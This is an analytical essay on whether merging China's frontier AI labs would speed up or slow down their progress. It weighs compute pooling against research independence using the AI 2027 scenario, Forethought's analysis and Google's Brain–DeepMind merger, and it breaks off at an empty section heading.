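# Whether merging China's AI labs would speed up or slow down its progress

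## What consolidation means and why its effect is disputed

China's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models come from a group of rival companies. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) are young firms that do little besides build models. Alibaba and ByteDance are internet giants that build models alongside much larger businesses. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April 2026 that these companies' best models trail the best American ones by several months or more. Chan also said the Chinese labs, especially the start-ups, are short of compute, the processing power needed to train, test and run AI models. They have less money than their American rivals, and US export controls keep them from getting the most advanced chips.

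Some forecasters expect the Chinese state to merge China's AI labs as the world approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They think that pooling chips and researchers would bring China close to the United States. Others think China got this far by having several independent teams, each free to try what the others would not, and that a merger would damage that independence. The two camps mostly agree on what progress requires, but they disagree about which requirement is scarce and how government control would affect the others.

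### What progress at the frontier consists of

The frontier means the most capable AI models at a given time, and a frontier lab is a developer working at or near that level. To stay there, a lab needs, first of all, large training runs. One run can occupy a great many chips for weeks or months, and the chips have to work together, so the number a developer can gather in one place limits the size of its model. If two labs each have half the chips needed for a frontier run, neither can train a frontier model alone, but they can train one by pooling their chips.

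Most of the work happens before the big run, in smaller experiments. Researchers change the model's design, its data or its training recipe, try the change on a small model, and usually find that it does not help. These experiments also use up chips, but the chips can sit in different buildings and belong to different companies. A merger therefore adds no experiments, except where the labs were repeating each other's. (They surely do some of that, since companies seldom advertise what failed.)

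Progress also depends on researchers' ideas and their judgement about what to test, how to read an ambiguous result from a small model, and when to commit the whole cluster to a hunch. Two teams with identical chips can therefore progress at very different speeds. Chan's testimony includes several Chinese examples of the benefits of good ideas. Many Chinese models use a "mixture-of-experts" design, which activates only part of the model for each piece of text. DeepSeek developed a form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the parts of a text to one another, that uses fewer computing resources, and Z.ai then adopted it. Moonshot built a different one that handles up to a million tokens (words or fragments of words) with far fewer computing resources.

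Better methods that reach the same capability with less compute go by the name of algorithmic progress. Multiply a lab's physical compute by the efficiency of its methods and the result is its effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency of methods

A made-up example shows why the two camps can accept this formula and still disagree. Suppose five equal labs merge, which immediately gives one project five times the compute. The separate labs would have made their methods three times as efficient each year, but the merged lab is slower and more cautious and only doubles its efficiency. Its advantage then shrinks by a factor of 1.5 every year and is gone after about four years. If the merged lab instead improves its methods 2.7-fold a year, its advantage lasts about fifteen years. Because the gain in compute happens once while the loss from slower methods compounds,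 someone who expects the decisive stage of AI within two years can accept much more bureaucracy than someone with a ten-year horizon.

### Four degrees of consolidation

Consolidation means bringing separate AI developers under one direction. The word covers arrangements that would do very different things to a research team:

1. Compulsory sharing of results. Each company keeps its staff, its chips and its plans, but the state obliges it to hand its findings or its trained models to the others. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note about American policy, includes a mild version: the leading developer would have to sell its rivals models trained with ten times less effective compute than its best one.
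2. Shared data centres. The companies stay separate and choose their own research, but draw on a common stock of chips that some outside body allocates. China has the beginnings of this. In 2023 the city of Beijing issued measures for pooling and managing compute across several cloud providers, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*. A national programme called East Data, West Computing has also steered data centres since 2022 to western provinces where land and power are cheap.
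3. Joint projects under one plan. The state sets a goal, divides the work among companies and institutes, and pays for much of it. Researchers keep their employers and lose some of their say over what to work on. China's chip industry comes closest today, with the electronics company Huawei coordinating a network of chip factories and equipment makers.
4. One merged lab under state command. A single leadership controls the chips, the staff and the research programme, whether it absorbs the other companies or closes all but the strongest. The Chinese project in *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast in the form of a story, is of this kind.

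Shared data centres would provide most of what the optimists want from a merger, because they could also supply enough chips for one very large training run. The harm that the pessimists fear comes mainly from joint projects and a merged lab. In principle, a government could therefore get most of the benefit and avoid most of the harm by having companies share only data centres. This may be hard in practice, because whoever allocates scarce chips has to decide which company trains its model first, and that is in effect a decision about research.

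### How Chinese AI development stands in December 2026

China is far from having a single merged lab. On 2 December 2026, Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) reported an official count of more than 6,600 AI enterprises. That figure covers the whole industry, including robots and smart devices, and very few of those firms train models near the frontier. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) gives a better idea of China's presence among leading models. It reported that Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 highest-ranked language models on one widely used index as of 10 March 2026.

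Firms are still entering China's AI model market. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reports that three major companies from other parts of the tech industry, the local equivalents of Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash, are now building language models from scratch.

The specialist labs have also chosen different strategies. According to Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), an August article on a Chinese business site, Moonshot bet on size with Kimi K3, a model of about three trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Z.ai put its extra compute into post-training, which refines a model after it has learned from a mass of text. DeepSeek is working on the efficiency of its infrastructure and wants to design its own chips. There is also much duplication. Each lab raises its own money. Moonshot raised about $7.5 billion in 2026, and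 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly hoped to spend a first outside investment of about 50 billion yuan (some $7.5 billion) within half a year. DeepSeek and Z.ai are each building a data centre on the scale of a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large power station.

The market may be producing some consolidation by itself. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026), a news digest relaying Bloomberg and Reuters, reports that in October DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion with the backing of Tencent, which has its own models. But a rival taking a stake in a company is very different from the state ordering a merger, and no state-ordered merger of Chinese AI labs had come to light by the start of December. The plans that the industry ministry set out on 2 December focus instead on breakthroughs in high-end chips and underlying algorithms, and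 on a national AI fund to draw in more private investment.

*China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) sums up the arrangement with an official slogan, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show." The state plans the energy, data centres and supply of graduates, while provinces and cities compete to attract companies. Yu calls the result "managed pluralism". The state's role in planning these resources also means it can change what the companies do.

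### Whether Beijing is pursuing AGI

A government would have a much stronger motive to take over the labs if it expected AGI within a few years than if it mainly wanted better factories and hospitals.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, presented this argument in 2025 as a dialogue between a Believer and a Skeptic. The Believer begins by noting that the Politburo, the Communist Party's inner leadership, stressed developing "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in spring 2023. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang and then President Xi Jinping within weeks of the company's breakthrough in early 2025. The Bank of China promised the AI industry a trillion yuan over five years. The heads of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all say openly that they are pursuing AGI.

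The Skeptic replies that the Chinese term can equally mean "general-purpose AI", and that the Party's newspaper explained it that way a couple of months after the Politburo meeting. When the industry ministry turned the slogan into a funding round, it listed AGI beside the metaverse and planned data centres of just 1,024 chips. The bank's trillion yuan also has to cover robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials. The Skeptic's point most relevant to consolidation is about chips. China added more than a million AI chips in 2024 by one estimate, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but they were spread across small and often underused sites. The Skeptic thinks nobody believed in AGI strongly enough to combine them.

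ChinaTalk sided with the Skeptic in the debate, finding no central push and no sign of a "whole nation" effort, but warned that this was a snapshot of early 2025. The evidence has changed only a little since then. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions "exploring pathways towards AGI development", which is new for a document of that rank. But *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) describes the wording as deliberately cautious and notes that the Chinese term for AGI is still ambiguous. The plan also has a section on "extraordinary measures" for technological self-reliance. According to Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, that section lists chips, machine tools, instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing, but not AI models. Chan told Congress flatly that AGI is not the policymakers' goal, and compared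 only the chip programme to the Manhattan Project.

The Jamestown Foundation makes the best case that China's government is pursuing AGI. It traces AGI from a research aim in the national AI plan of 2017, through city and provincial programmes, to the State Council's "AI+" policy of August 2025. The local programmes explicitly pursue AGI, but the evidence about the top leadership is weaker, since the argument has to read AGI into a 2018 speech by Xi that never used the term. A leadership could also want AGI badly and still prefer to have many firms working on it. Even in Jamestown's account, the companies remain separate. The state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance are supposed to turn breakthroughs into products at scale. The "AI+" policy, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, itself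 backs research along various paths and a flourishing open-source community.

The effect of a merger may also depend on its timing. The Carnegie Endowment finds that since 2017 China's leaders have relaxed AI policy when they felt technologically weak and tightened it when they felt strong. This is roughly the opposite of the common expectation that Beijing would merge the labs out of alarm at falling behind. The pattern comes from rules on content and on big tech companies, so it may not hold for a national research project. If it does, Beijing would merge the labs when they were doing well separately, and a merger could then do the most damage.

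### The general case for and against one project

Forethought's note sets out the general arguments, though it considers whether American AGI development should be centralised in a single project. The main reason centralising might speed up progress is that it would pool compute. One project might also get the same returns for less money than two. However, a central project would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer projects could mean less innovation. Forethought gives these drawbacks a line each and does not try to measure them. It calls the overall effect "very unclear" and leans tentatively against centralising. That lean comes from fear of concentrated power, so the note's conclusion is not evidence that mergers slow research.

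Much of this also applies to China. The compute argument is probably stronger there, because labs with few chips have more to gain from combining them. The worry about innovation is probably stronger too, because a lab that cannot advance by buying more chips depends on better methods and the people who think of them. Forethought also points out that teams inside a single project can still race one another. A merged Chinese project could preserve some rivalry this way if its managers were willing to fund competing teams.

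Forethought argues that rising costs will push the industry towards fewer projects, but not necessarily to one, because a second project is viable as long as AGI earns more than double what it costs to train. Chinese labs are far from meeting that condition. By Huxiu's figures, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot together bring in only about $2 billion a year, far less than DeepSeek alone hoped to spend in six months. Investors are covering the difference for now. If they stop, the number of labs could fall even if the government doesn't order any mergers.

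Pooling the labs' chips would also be complicated. Chinese-made chips accounted for 41 percent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, according to Chan's testimony, and Huawei made about half of those. Huawei's chips run on different software from Nvidia's, so a merged lab would have several kinds of hardware that it could not simply combine into one giant cluster.

Forethought's discussion of security hardly applies to China. It considers whether China would find it harder to steal from a single American project, whereas many leading Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download. A merged state lab might stop publishing, and Chinese developers outside it would then lose models they now build on. Xi reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI in July 2026, though contributors to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* expected stricter rules on what companies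 may release.

Finally, Forethought allows that China might centralise faster and more efficiently than the United States. Beijing does face fewer legal obstacles to ordering a merger. But the optimists' case depends on Beijing's ability to run the lab afterwards, and Forethought offers no evidence about that.

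## The merged national project in the AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives the most detailed published case that a merger would help China. It runs month by month from mid-2025 and has two invented companies: OpenBrain, the leading American lab, and DeepCent, the leading Chinese one. Several supplements contain the numbers behind the story. Co-author Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the team tried to get the main points right and then filled in specifics that were each unlikely.

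### How the merger unfolds

By mid-2026 in the story, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. China's leader has always preferred factories to software companies, but he gives in when hawks in the Party warn him that he can no longer ignore the race to AGI.

The merger starts with compulsory sharing. For the first few months the companies exchange only ideas, because each is still finishing its existing work. By the end of 2026 they are also exchanging model weights (a model's trained parameters) and dividing jobs among their data centres, so that one site trains a new model while another runs experiments. Within about a year all the best researchers have joined a collective led by DeepCent.

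In the scenario, the state builds a "Centralized Development Zone" at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a giant data centre, offices and secure housing for the researchers. The merged project uses almost 50 percent of China's AI compute, and over 80 percent of new chips go to Tianwan. According to the AI Futures Project's notes to the web version, these figures aren't higher because much of the remaining compute runs things like social network recommendations or sits in small, scattered clusters, and because some companies don't want to give up all the chips they have ordered. Tianwan has enough electricity for the largest single cluster in the world, but China won't have enough chips to fill it for at least a year.

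In the scenario, China narrows the gap through theft rather than the merger. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), one of the supplements, puts China about six months behind until early 2027. Chinese spies then steal the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model. DeepCent is two months behind by August and three months behind by November. The merger serves to keep China in the race while OpenBrain uses its own AIs to speed up its research.

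### How concentration offsets a national deficit

Many readers thought the scenario underrated China. *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project's reply, bases its argument on each country's share of the world's advanced AI chips. It estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent, China about 15 percent and everyone else 10 percent. It expected this fivefold American advantage over China to change little through 2027.

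But no lab has a whole country's chips. Google, probably the richest in compute, had about 15 percent of the world total, OpenAI had 5–10 percent, and DeepSeek had barely 1 percent. What matters, in the authors' view, is how much compute a single project can use. They assume that China pools 10 of its 15 percentage points, while the American companies stay separate and the largest grows to 15–20 percent. The American advantage then depends heavily on what one compares:

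- country against country: 75 ÷ 15 = 5
- Google against DeepSeek, before any merger: 15 ÷ 1 = 15
- the American leader against a merged Chinese project: 15 ÷ 10 to 20 ÷ 10 = 1.5 to 2

The authors conclude that China would trail by only three to six months. They don't show how they convert a ratio of compute into months, but another of their supplements allows a rough check. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projects that the leading company's compute will grow 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, the leader had two-thirds of its current compute about four months ago and half of it about seven months ago. A deficit of 1.5 to 2 times therefore implies a lag of about four to seven months, which is close to the authors' estimate.

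By the same check, a separate lab with a fifteenth of the leader's compute should be more than two years behind. Yet AI 2027 puts DeepCent only six months behind before the merger, and all the big companies in both countries within a year or so of each other. It explains that research secrets leak, because companies read each other's papers, study each other's models and hire each other's staff. I think this is right, but it weakens the case for merging. If ideas already spread between labs, a separate DeepSeek gets much of the benefit of its rivals' experiments, and a merger mainly adds a bigger training run.

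The authors call their assumptions conservative, meaning generous to China. They assume that the United States enforces its chip controls poorly and that China centralises almost all its compute by 2027. Another assumption, about how concentrated compute is among American companies, may be ungenerous to China. Lifland told AXRP in August 2026 that it had turned out less concentrated than the scenario assumed. If the American leader had only 10 percent of compute, a Chinese project with 10 percent would be level with it. China would need to have that much to pool, and Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's current share at around 11 percent.

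### Where the pooled chips come from

In this argument, "pooling" means both combining the AI labs and taking chips away from other uses. Dean estimates in his compute supplement that China used 14 percent of the world's AI compute in late 2024, but that only a fifth of that went to developing AGI, so all of China's AGI efforts together had about 3 percent of the world total. Merging them all without taking chips from other uses would have produced a project about three times the size of DeepSeek.

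The rest of the increase, from 3 percent to 10 percent or more, comes from chips that were doing something else, such as recommending videos. A government could order that change without merging any labs. Companies might also make it by themselves. Dean expects Google to raise the share of its compute that goes to AGI development from about 30 percent to 90 percent by the end of 2027, and Meta to go from about 30 to 80 percent, with no order from Washington. If Alibaba and ByteDance did the same, China would have larger AI projects and still have several of them. (Either way, the companies would lose some of the business that those chips support, a cost that the authors don't count.)

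The figures for China also differ from one part of the authors' work to another:

| Where the figure appears | China's share of world AI compute | What the merged project gets |
|---|---|---|
| Story, mid-2026 (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | 12% | Almost 50% of China's compute and over 80% of new chips |
| Story, August 2027 (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | 10% | "Almost all" of China's compute, though a note gives figures that add up to 75% |
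| Online summary, 2026 (AI Futures Project) | Not given | All new chips; the new site alone has 10% of world compute |
| Compute supplement, end of 2027 (Dean) | About 12% in the summary, 13% in the text | 90% of China's compute, or 12% of the world total |
| *Why America Wins* (AI Futures Project) | 15% | 10 of the 15 points, or two-thirds |

The online summary differs most from the story. In the story, the Tianwan site has 2 million H100-equivalents in February 2027 (one H100-equivalent is the compute of one Nvidia H100 chip). Dean puts the world total at 40 million at the end of 2026, so the site has about 5 percent of it, half the share the summary gives for 2026.

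The starting point is uncertain too. Dean says in one place that China devoted 20 percent of its compute to AGI in 2024, or 3 percent of the world's compute. Elsewhere he says it devoted 40 percent, or 2 percent of the world's, although 40 percent of China's compute would be more than 5 percent of the world's. Depending on which figure is right, the national project multiplies China's AGI compute by between a little over two and six.

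Some of these differences would change the forecast. If DeepCent has 75 percent of China's compute in August 2027, it has 7.5 percent of the world's compute, and OpenBrain has 20 percent. That gives OpenBrain an advantage of about 2.7 to 1, which corresponds to a DeepCent lag of nine or ten months by the rough check above.

### Whether talent matters less than compute

China graduates twice as many PhDs in science and engineering as the United States, and some critics said AI 2027 ignored this. The AI Futures Project replies that leaks keep any gap in methods small, and that the United States is probably ahead on methods anyway. Its main argument, though, is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. Even if AIs made the research workforce 1,000 times larger, and each were as good as the best human researchers, progress would be only 25 times faster, so having two to four times as much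 human talent would hardly matter.

The 25-fold figure comes from Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*. They imagine a lab that has 30 AI workers for every human researcher, each working 30 times as fast, with no extra chips. That is 900 times as much labour. They then estimate the effect in four steps:

1. Researchers who work 30 times as fast have a thirtieth of the compute for each day's work. The authors guess that this cuts their progress per day's work to 22 percent of normal. Multiplying 30 by 0.22 gives a speed-up of about 7.
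2. Having 30 times as many workers helps much less than 30-fold, because they are all waiting for the same chips. The authors guess a factor of 3.
3. Making every worker as good as the lab's best researcher adds a factor of 2.5.
4. The AIs are mostly copies of one another and share the same blind spots. This multiplies progress by something between 0.25 and 0.95.

The result is about 26, with a range from 8 to 139. A second method, based on a survey of five current or former employees of leading labs, gave 24. A third gave 417, which the authors thought was too high.

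The evidence for the forecast is thin. Step 1 relies on informal polls. In one, six AI safety researchers gave a median estimate that they would work at 60 percent of their current speed with a tenth of the compute. The authors lowered this to 40 percent because frontier research needs more compute. They call the polls nonscientific, and in December 2025 they added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

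It still seems right to me that adding researchers to the same chips must bring diminishing returns, so China can't win simply by having more PhDs. But a merger would keep the number of researchers the same and change who decides what they work on, and on the question of who decides, the same supplement supports the opposite conclusion.

Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight people who work or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind to compare two versions of their company, one where everyone is as good as its best researcher and one where everyone is as good as its median researcher. The median answer was that the first would progress 6.25 times as fast. Better choice of experiments alone accounted for a factor of 3.25. By the authors' own estimate, a tenfold cut in compute slows research by a factor of only 2.5. So replacing median judgement with the best judgement does more for research than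 ten times the compute. (Compute also pays for bigger training runs, which this comparison leaves out. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by co-author Scott Alexander, attributes about half of AI scaling since 2020 to better algorithms.)

This judgement, which Lifland calls research taste, is now central to his forecasts. He told AXRP that a lab with five times better taste gets five times as much value from the same experiments. Even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only about 15-fold. If he's right, a merger that left China's best researchers in charge of ten times the compute would be very powerful, but handing their decisions to a committee could waste most of the gain.

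AI 2027 also points out that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because, by Dean's estimate, about a third of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to serving customers and only 4 percent to research experiments.

Other forecasters give talent more weight. A 2026 Anthropic post calls compute the most important ingredient, but lists talent among the reasons Chinese labs have stayed close, along with distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and loopholes in export controls. *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, a scenario with slower progress, treats research taste as very important. In it, a centralised China edges into the lead with more compute than the United States and about twice as much research taste, adjusted for quality. That scenario too assumes that centralising leaves the researchers' judgement intact.

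### The costs the authors count and the one they leave out

AI 2027 acknowledges some drawbacks. DeepCent needs more chips than OpenBrain for the same work because its chips are worse on average. Its mix of hardware also makes its training code more complicated, slower and more likely to fail. In the story, these problems mostly disappear "within a month or so" because DeepCent uses the stolen Agent-2 to work on them. A real merged lab that hadn't stolen a model like that would have these problems for longer.

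*Why America Wins* says that many researchers would quit if a government isolated them on a military base and banned their phones, and gives this as a reason neither country will stop leaks completely. The Chinese project in AI 2027 comes fairly close to those conditions. It has secure housing beside a nuclear plant, and Dean expects China to silo and monitor its staff aggressively through mid-2027. He also expects China's leading lab to grow to about 1,000 people and then to limit its most valuable secrets to between 100 and 300. Nobody in the scenario seems to resign over these conditions.

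The largest omission is any lasting loss of research productivity from the merger. AI 2027 has DeepCent progressing at half OpenBrain's pace afterwards, and attributes this mainly to a shortage of compute. It makes no deduction for slower approvals, risk-averse managers, or promising projects cancelled because the new leadership prefers another approach. It does take this kind of loss seriously in the United States, where the President's advisers warn that nationalising OpenBrain would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and he holds off. No one in Beijing raises the same objection. AI 2027 also penalises a workforce of identical AIs for its lack of diversity, but applies no penalty when a country replaces several independent labs with one. The penalty for merging labs should be much smaller, since people in one lab still differ from each other, but it is unlikely to be zero.

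Merging could also end duplicated experiments, a gain that "AI 2027" leaves out. The companies in the story share their findings, but the scenario never estimates the benefit, so readers can't tell from its model whether a merger would make research faster or slower overall.

The omission does little harm within the story because events move so quickly. The merger begins in mid-2026, and by March 2027 OpenBrain has an AI that codes better than any human. Soon AIs are doing most of the research, so how well DeepCent manages its people hardly matters. It would matter much more if AI progress were slower. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts AI progress in 2025 at roughly 65 percent of the story's pace. The group's next scenario, *AI 2040*, has superintelligence arriving in 2030 unless governments act to delay it.

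The previous section used made-up growth rates, with methods improving threefold a year in separate labs and twofold in a merged one. At those rates, the merged lab's methods would fall behind by a factor of about 1.4 over nine months, much less than the threefold gain from combining China's AGI efforts. After three years they would be behind by a factor of 3.4, which would cancel the gain.

### What has happened since

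In the scenario, Chinese labs are sharing model weights and sending more than 90 percent of new chips to Tianwan by the end of 2026. The real labs are still competing. On 19 June 2026, about when the fictional merger begins, *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were building ever larger models and competing aggressively on price. Two weeks earlier, *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) had called the domestic competition brutal. Peng describes DeepSeek's October funding round as one of the largest private rounds any AI company has raised.

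The missed date alone is weak evidence against a later merger, because *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts real progress at 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, events set in mid-2026 would be due in early 2027. Beijing's decision to let China's labs go on competing in 2026 is stronger evidence, because some of the conditions for a merger were already in place. The labs were short of chips and several months behind, much as *AI 2027* had predicted. In the scenario, China's leaders also come to believe that AGI is close and decisive, but there is still little sign that the real leaders believe this.

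## Google's merger of Brain and DeepMind

*AI 2027* assumes that merging China's AI labs causes no lasting loss of research productivity. The closest real test of that assumption is Google's merger of its two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind on 20 April 2023. Brain had produced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and DeepMind was known for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Alba and Love (2023) reported that day that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised a single team backed by Google's computing resources would significantly speed up progress.

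### Why Google combined them

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and for years let it run largely on its own. The London lab had Google's money and hardware and, as the start-up news site Sifted noted, the freedom to do blue-sky research. Its founders still wanted to leave. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on a biography of DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, he and a colleague got the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion for a spin-out, and lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree.

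Before the merger, several teams at Google were building similar models. Jeff Dean, who co-founded Brain, told the podcast Latent Space that Brain had a team working on large language models, while other teams in Brain and Google Research worked on models that handle images as well as text. DeepMind had its own models, Chinchilla and Flamingo. In a one-page memo, Dean called this stupid because it split Google's chips and its best people. He proposed building one model that would be good at everything, and named it Gemini partly because the two labs were like twins coming together.

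Brain also rationed its chips, and quotas make it hard for anyone to gather enough for a very large training run. The podcast's hosts asked Jeff Dean about a former colleague's diagnosis that OpenAI would bet everything on one model, whereas everyone at Google had a quota. Dean somewhat agreed.

Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and Google declared a "code red". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, quotes Hassabis as saying that even Google lacked the compute for two frontier projects. This is good evidence for the optimists about a Chinese merger. By the AI Futures Project's estimate, Google alone had as much advanced AI compute in 2024 as all of China. If Google couldn't afford two frontier projects, China would seem to have far too little compute for five. (Google also had to run its search engine and cloud business,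 so its labs never had all of that compute.)

### From the merger to first place

The two labs had different cultures and code, and The Information reported in 2023 that they were still reconciling everything from remote work to programming. They managed it fairly quickly. Google launched the first Gemini models on 6 December 2023 (Liedtke and O'Brien, 2023, *Google’s Gemini AI launches to the public*), less than eight months after the merger. In an April 2024 note, *Building for our AI future*, Pichai credited the merger with helping to accelerate Gemini. He also described combining Google's machine-learning infrastructure and developer teams, partly to allocate compute better.

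Some staff were unhappy after the merger. In June 2024 Bloomberg Businessweek interviewed about two dozen Google employees. According to PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products*, some researchers resented guidelines they felt management had forced on them, and two people described growing fatigue. Hassabis was reportedly unhappy with the focus on commercial products. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Demis Hassabis reportedly 'deeply frustrated' by Google AI Deepmind merger* cites insiders who said he made organisational changes to restore the importance of pure research.

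Google's models kept improving through all this. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one score and records how each model ranked at release. Its *Gemini 2.5 Pro (Jun 2025)* ranks that model second of 120. Its *Gemini 3 Pro* ranks that model, released on 18 November 2025, first of 147. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025) also reports that Google had the leading language model on the testing company's index for the first time.

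Google had taken 31 months to get there, and its lead was narrow. When Artificial Analysis next revised its index, Gemini 3 Pro came third, two points behind OpenAI's best model, The Decoder reported. Gemini 3.1 Pro regained first place in early 2026, four points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

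### The slump and recovery of 2026

By June 2026 the forecasting firm FutureSearch judged Google to be six to nine months behind the frontier in language models. Google had promised to release Gemini 3.5 Pro that month, but *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the model missed three deadlines. By August Google's strongest released model ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs.

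Three DeepMind engineers blamed the delays on Google's failure to prioritize coding. One of them traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was busy protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat. Meanwhile, its rivals were getting ahead in coding and in agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. If the engineer is right, the merged lab was making its most damaging mistake several months before it first topped the rankings.

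On 5 August 2026 Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of the lab, and Jeff Dean left with three senior colleagues to found a start-up. Google said the two moves were unconnected (Axios, *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026). Two days later, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues wrote in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (2026) that Google's chance of leading again had dropped to zero. They blamed a bureaucratic, slow and timid culture, and pointed out that DeepMind had a chatbot a year before ChatGPT but was not allowed to release it.

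Google regained the lead within twelve weeks. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Google back among the top three labs on 30 September, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked Google first four weeks later. By 18 November OpenAI and Anthropic had moved ahead again, and Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked Neon, Google's fourth release in seven weeks, third.

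The new leadership probably deserves little credit for this recovery, since Google said it had begun training Gemini 4 before Hassabis stepped back. It is also risky to judge a merger from a single date, because Google's would have looked like a triumph in November 2025, a failure in August 2026, and a triumph again in October 2026.

### Who left and why

Departures are the clearest sign that the merger had a downside. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a company that tracks researchers and engineers through public information. In the quarter of the merger, DeepMind hired about 12 of them for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring about two for each one who left.

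DeepMind probably gained specialists in language models and multimodal systems overall, although Zeki also finds that it is losing ground in language models. Zeki bases this on shares, as such specialists made up 19.2 percent of the people who left in the past year and 15.6 percent of those who joined. But two people joined for each one who left, so for every 100 departures the lab would lose about 19 specialists and gain about 31. It did lose some who are very hard to replace, including Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, who went to OpenAI.

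Some of the reasons are closely tied to the merger. DeepMind had attracted people who wanted to do open-ended science, but the combined lab increasingly organised itself around Gemini. The lab also made publishing harder. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers. Thirteen of the main AlphaFold paper's 29 authors have now left, and Google has moved most of the team to other projects, some of them related to Gemini.

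Employees also told Nolan that people were leaving because rivals offered a lot of cash and because they wanted shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. Some staff resigned over Google's contract with the Pentagon. Brain and DeepMind would have faced most of these pressures even if they had stayed separate.

### What the merger contributed

The strongest argument for the merger is that it let Google concentrate its chips and best people on one large model. Jeff Dean and Hassabis both describe this as the purpose, and the first Gemini model arrived soon afterwards. Neither is neutral, but their explanation fits what frontier training requires.

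It is much harder to say how far the merger, rather than Google's wealth, produced the later results. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* gives Alphabet's capital spending as $91.4 billion in 2025, with $175–185 billion planned for 2026. Google also designs its own AI chips (TPUs) and had Search and YouTube long before 2023. It could have given one of its labs most of the chips and left the other to do basic research, which might have worked as well with less upheaval. Nobody can test this, but OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier without merging with anyone, so Google may have needed only to concentrate its compute in one lab, whichever lab that was.

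The merger also did not settle who got the chips. Kan and colleagues say Gemini and Google's cloud business fought over compute for years afterwards. They estimate that between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027, Google will ship more than 20 percent of its TPUs directly to Anthropic, one of Gemini's strongest competitors. Selling chips to a rival can be very profitable for Google as a whole while leaving its own researchers short. So even a company with one owner and one AI lab did not pool its compute the way *AI 2027* expects China to.

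Meta is a rough comparison because it gathered its AI work into a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, in 2025. Its results a year later were respectable. Meta ranked ahead of Google in August 2026, and in October its Muse Wonder model scored 1,659 on Artificial Analysis' test of office work, against 1,609 for Gemini 4 Carbon. But Meta was also spending heavily to hire other labs' researchers, and 21 percent of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went there. Its improvement may owe more to the new people than to the new structure. Its retention was unremarkable, with three people hired for each departure in 2025, compared with almost six at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. Moonshot, a small Chinese lab that a state merger would absorb, scored higher than both Meta and Google on the office-work test, with 1,678 for its Kimi K3.1 Pro, though this is only one measure.

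### Whether the same conditions hold in China

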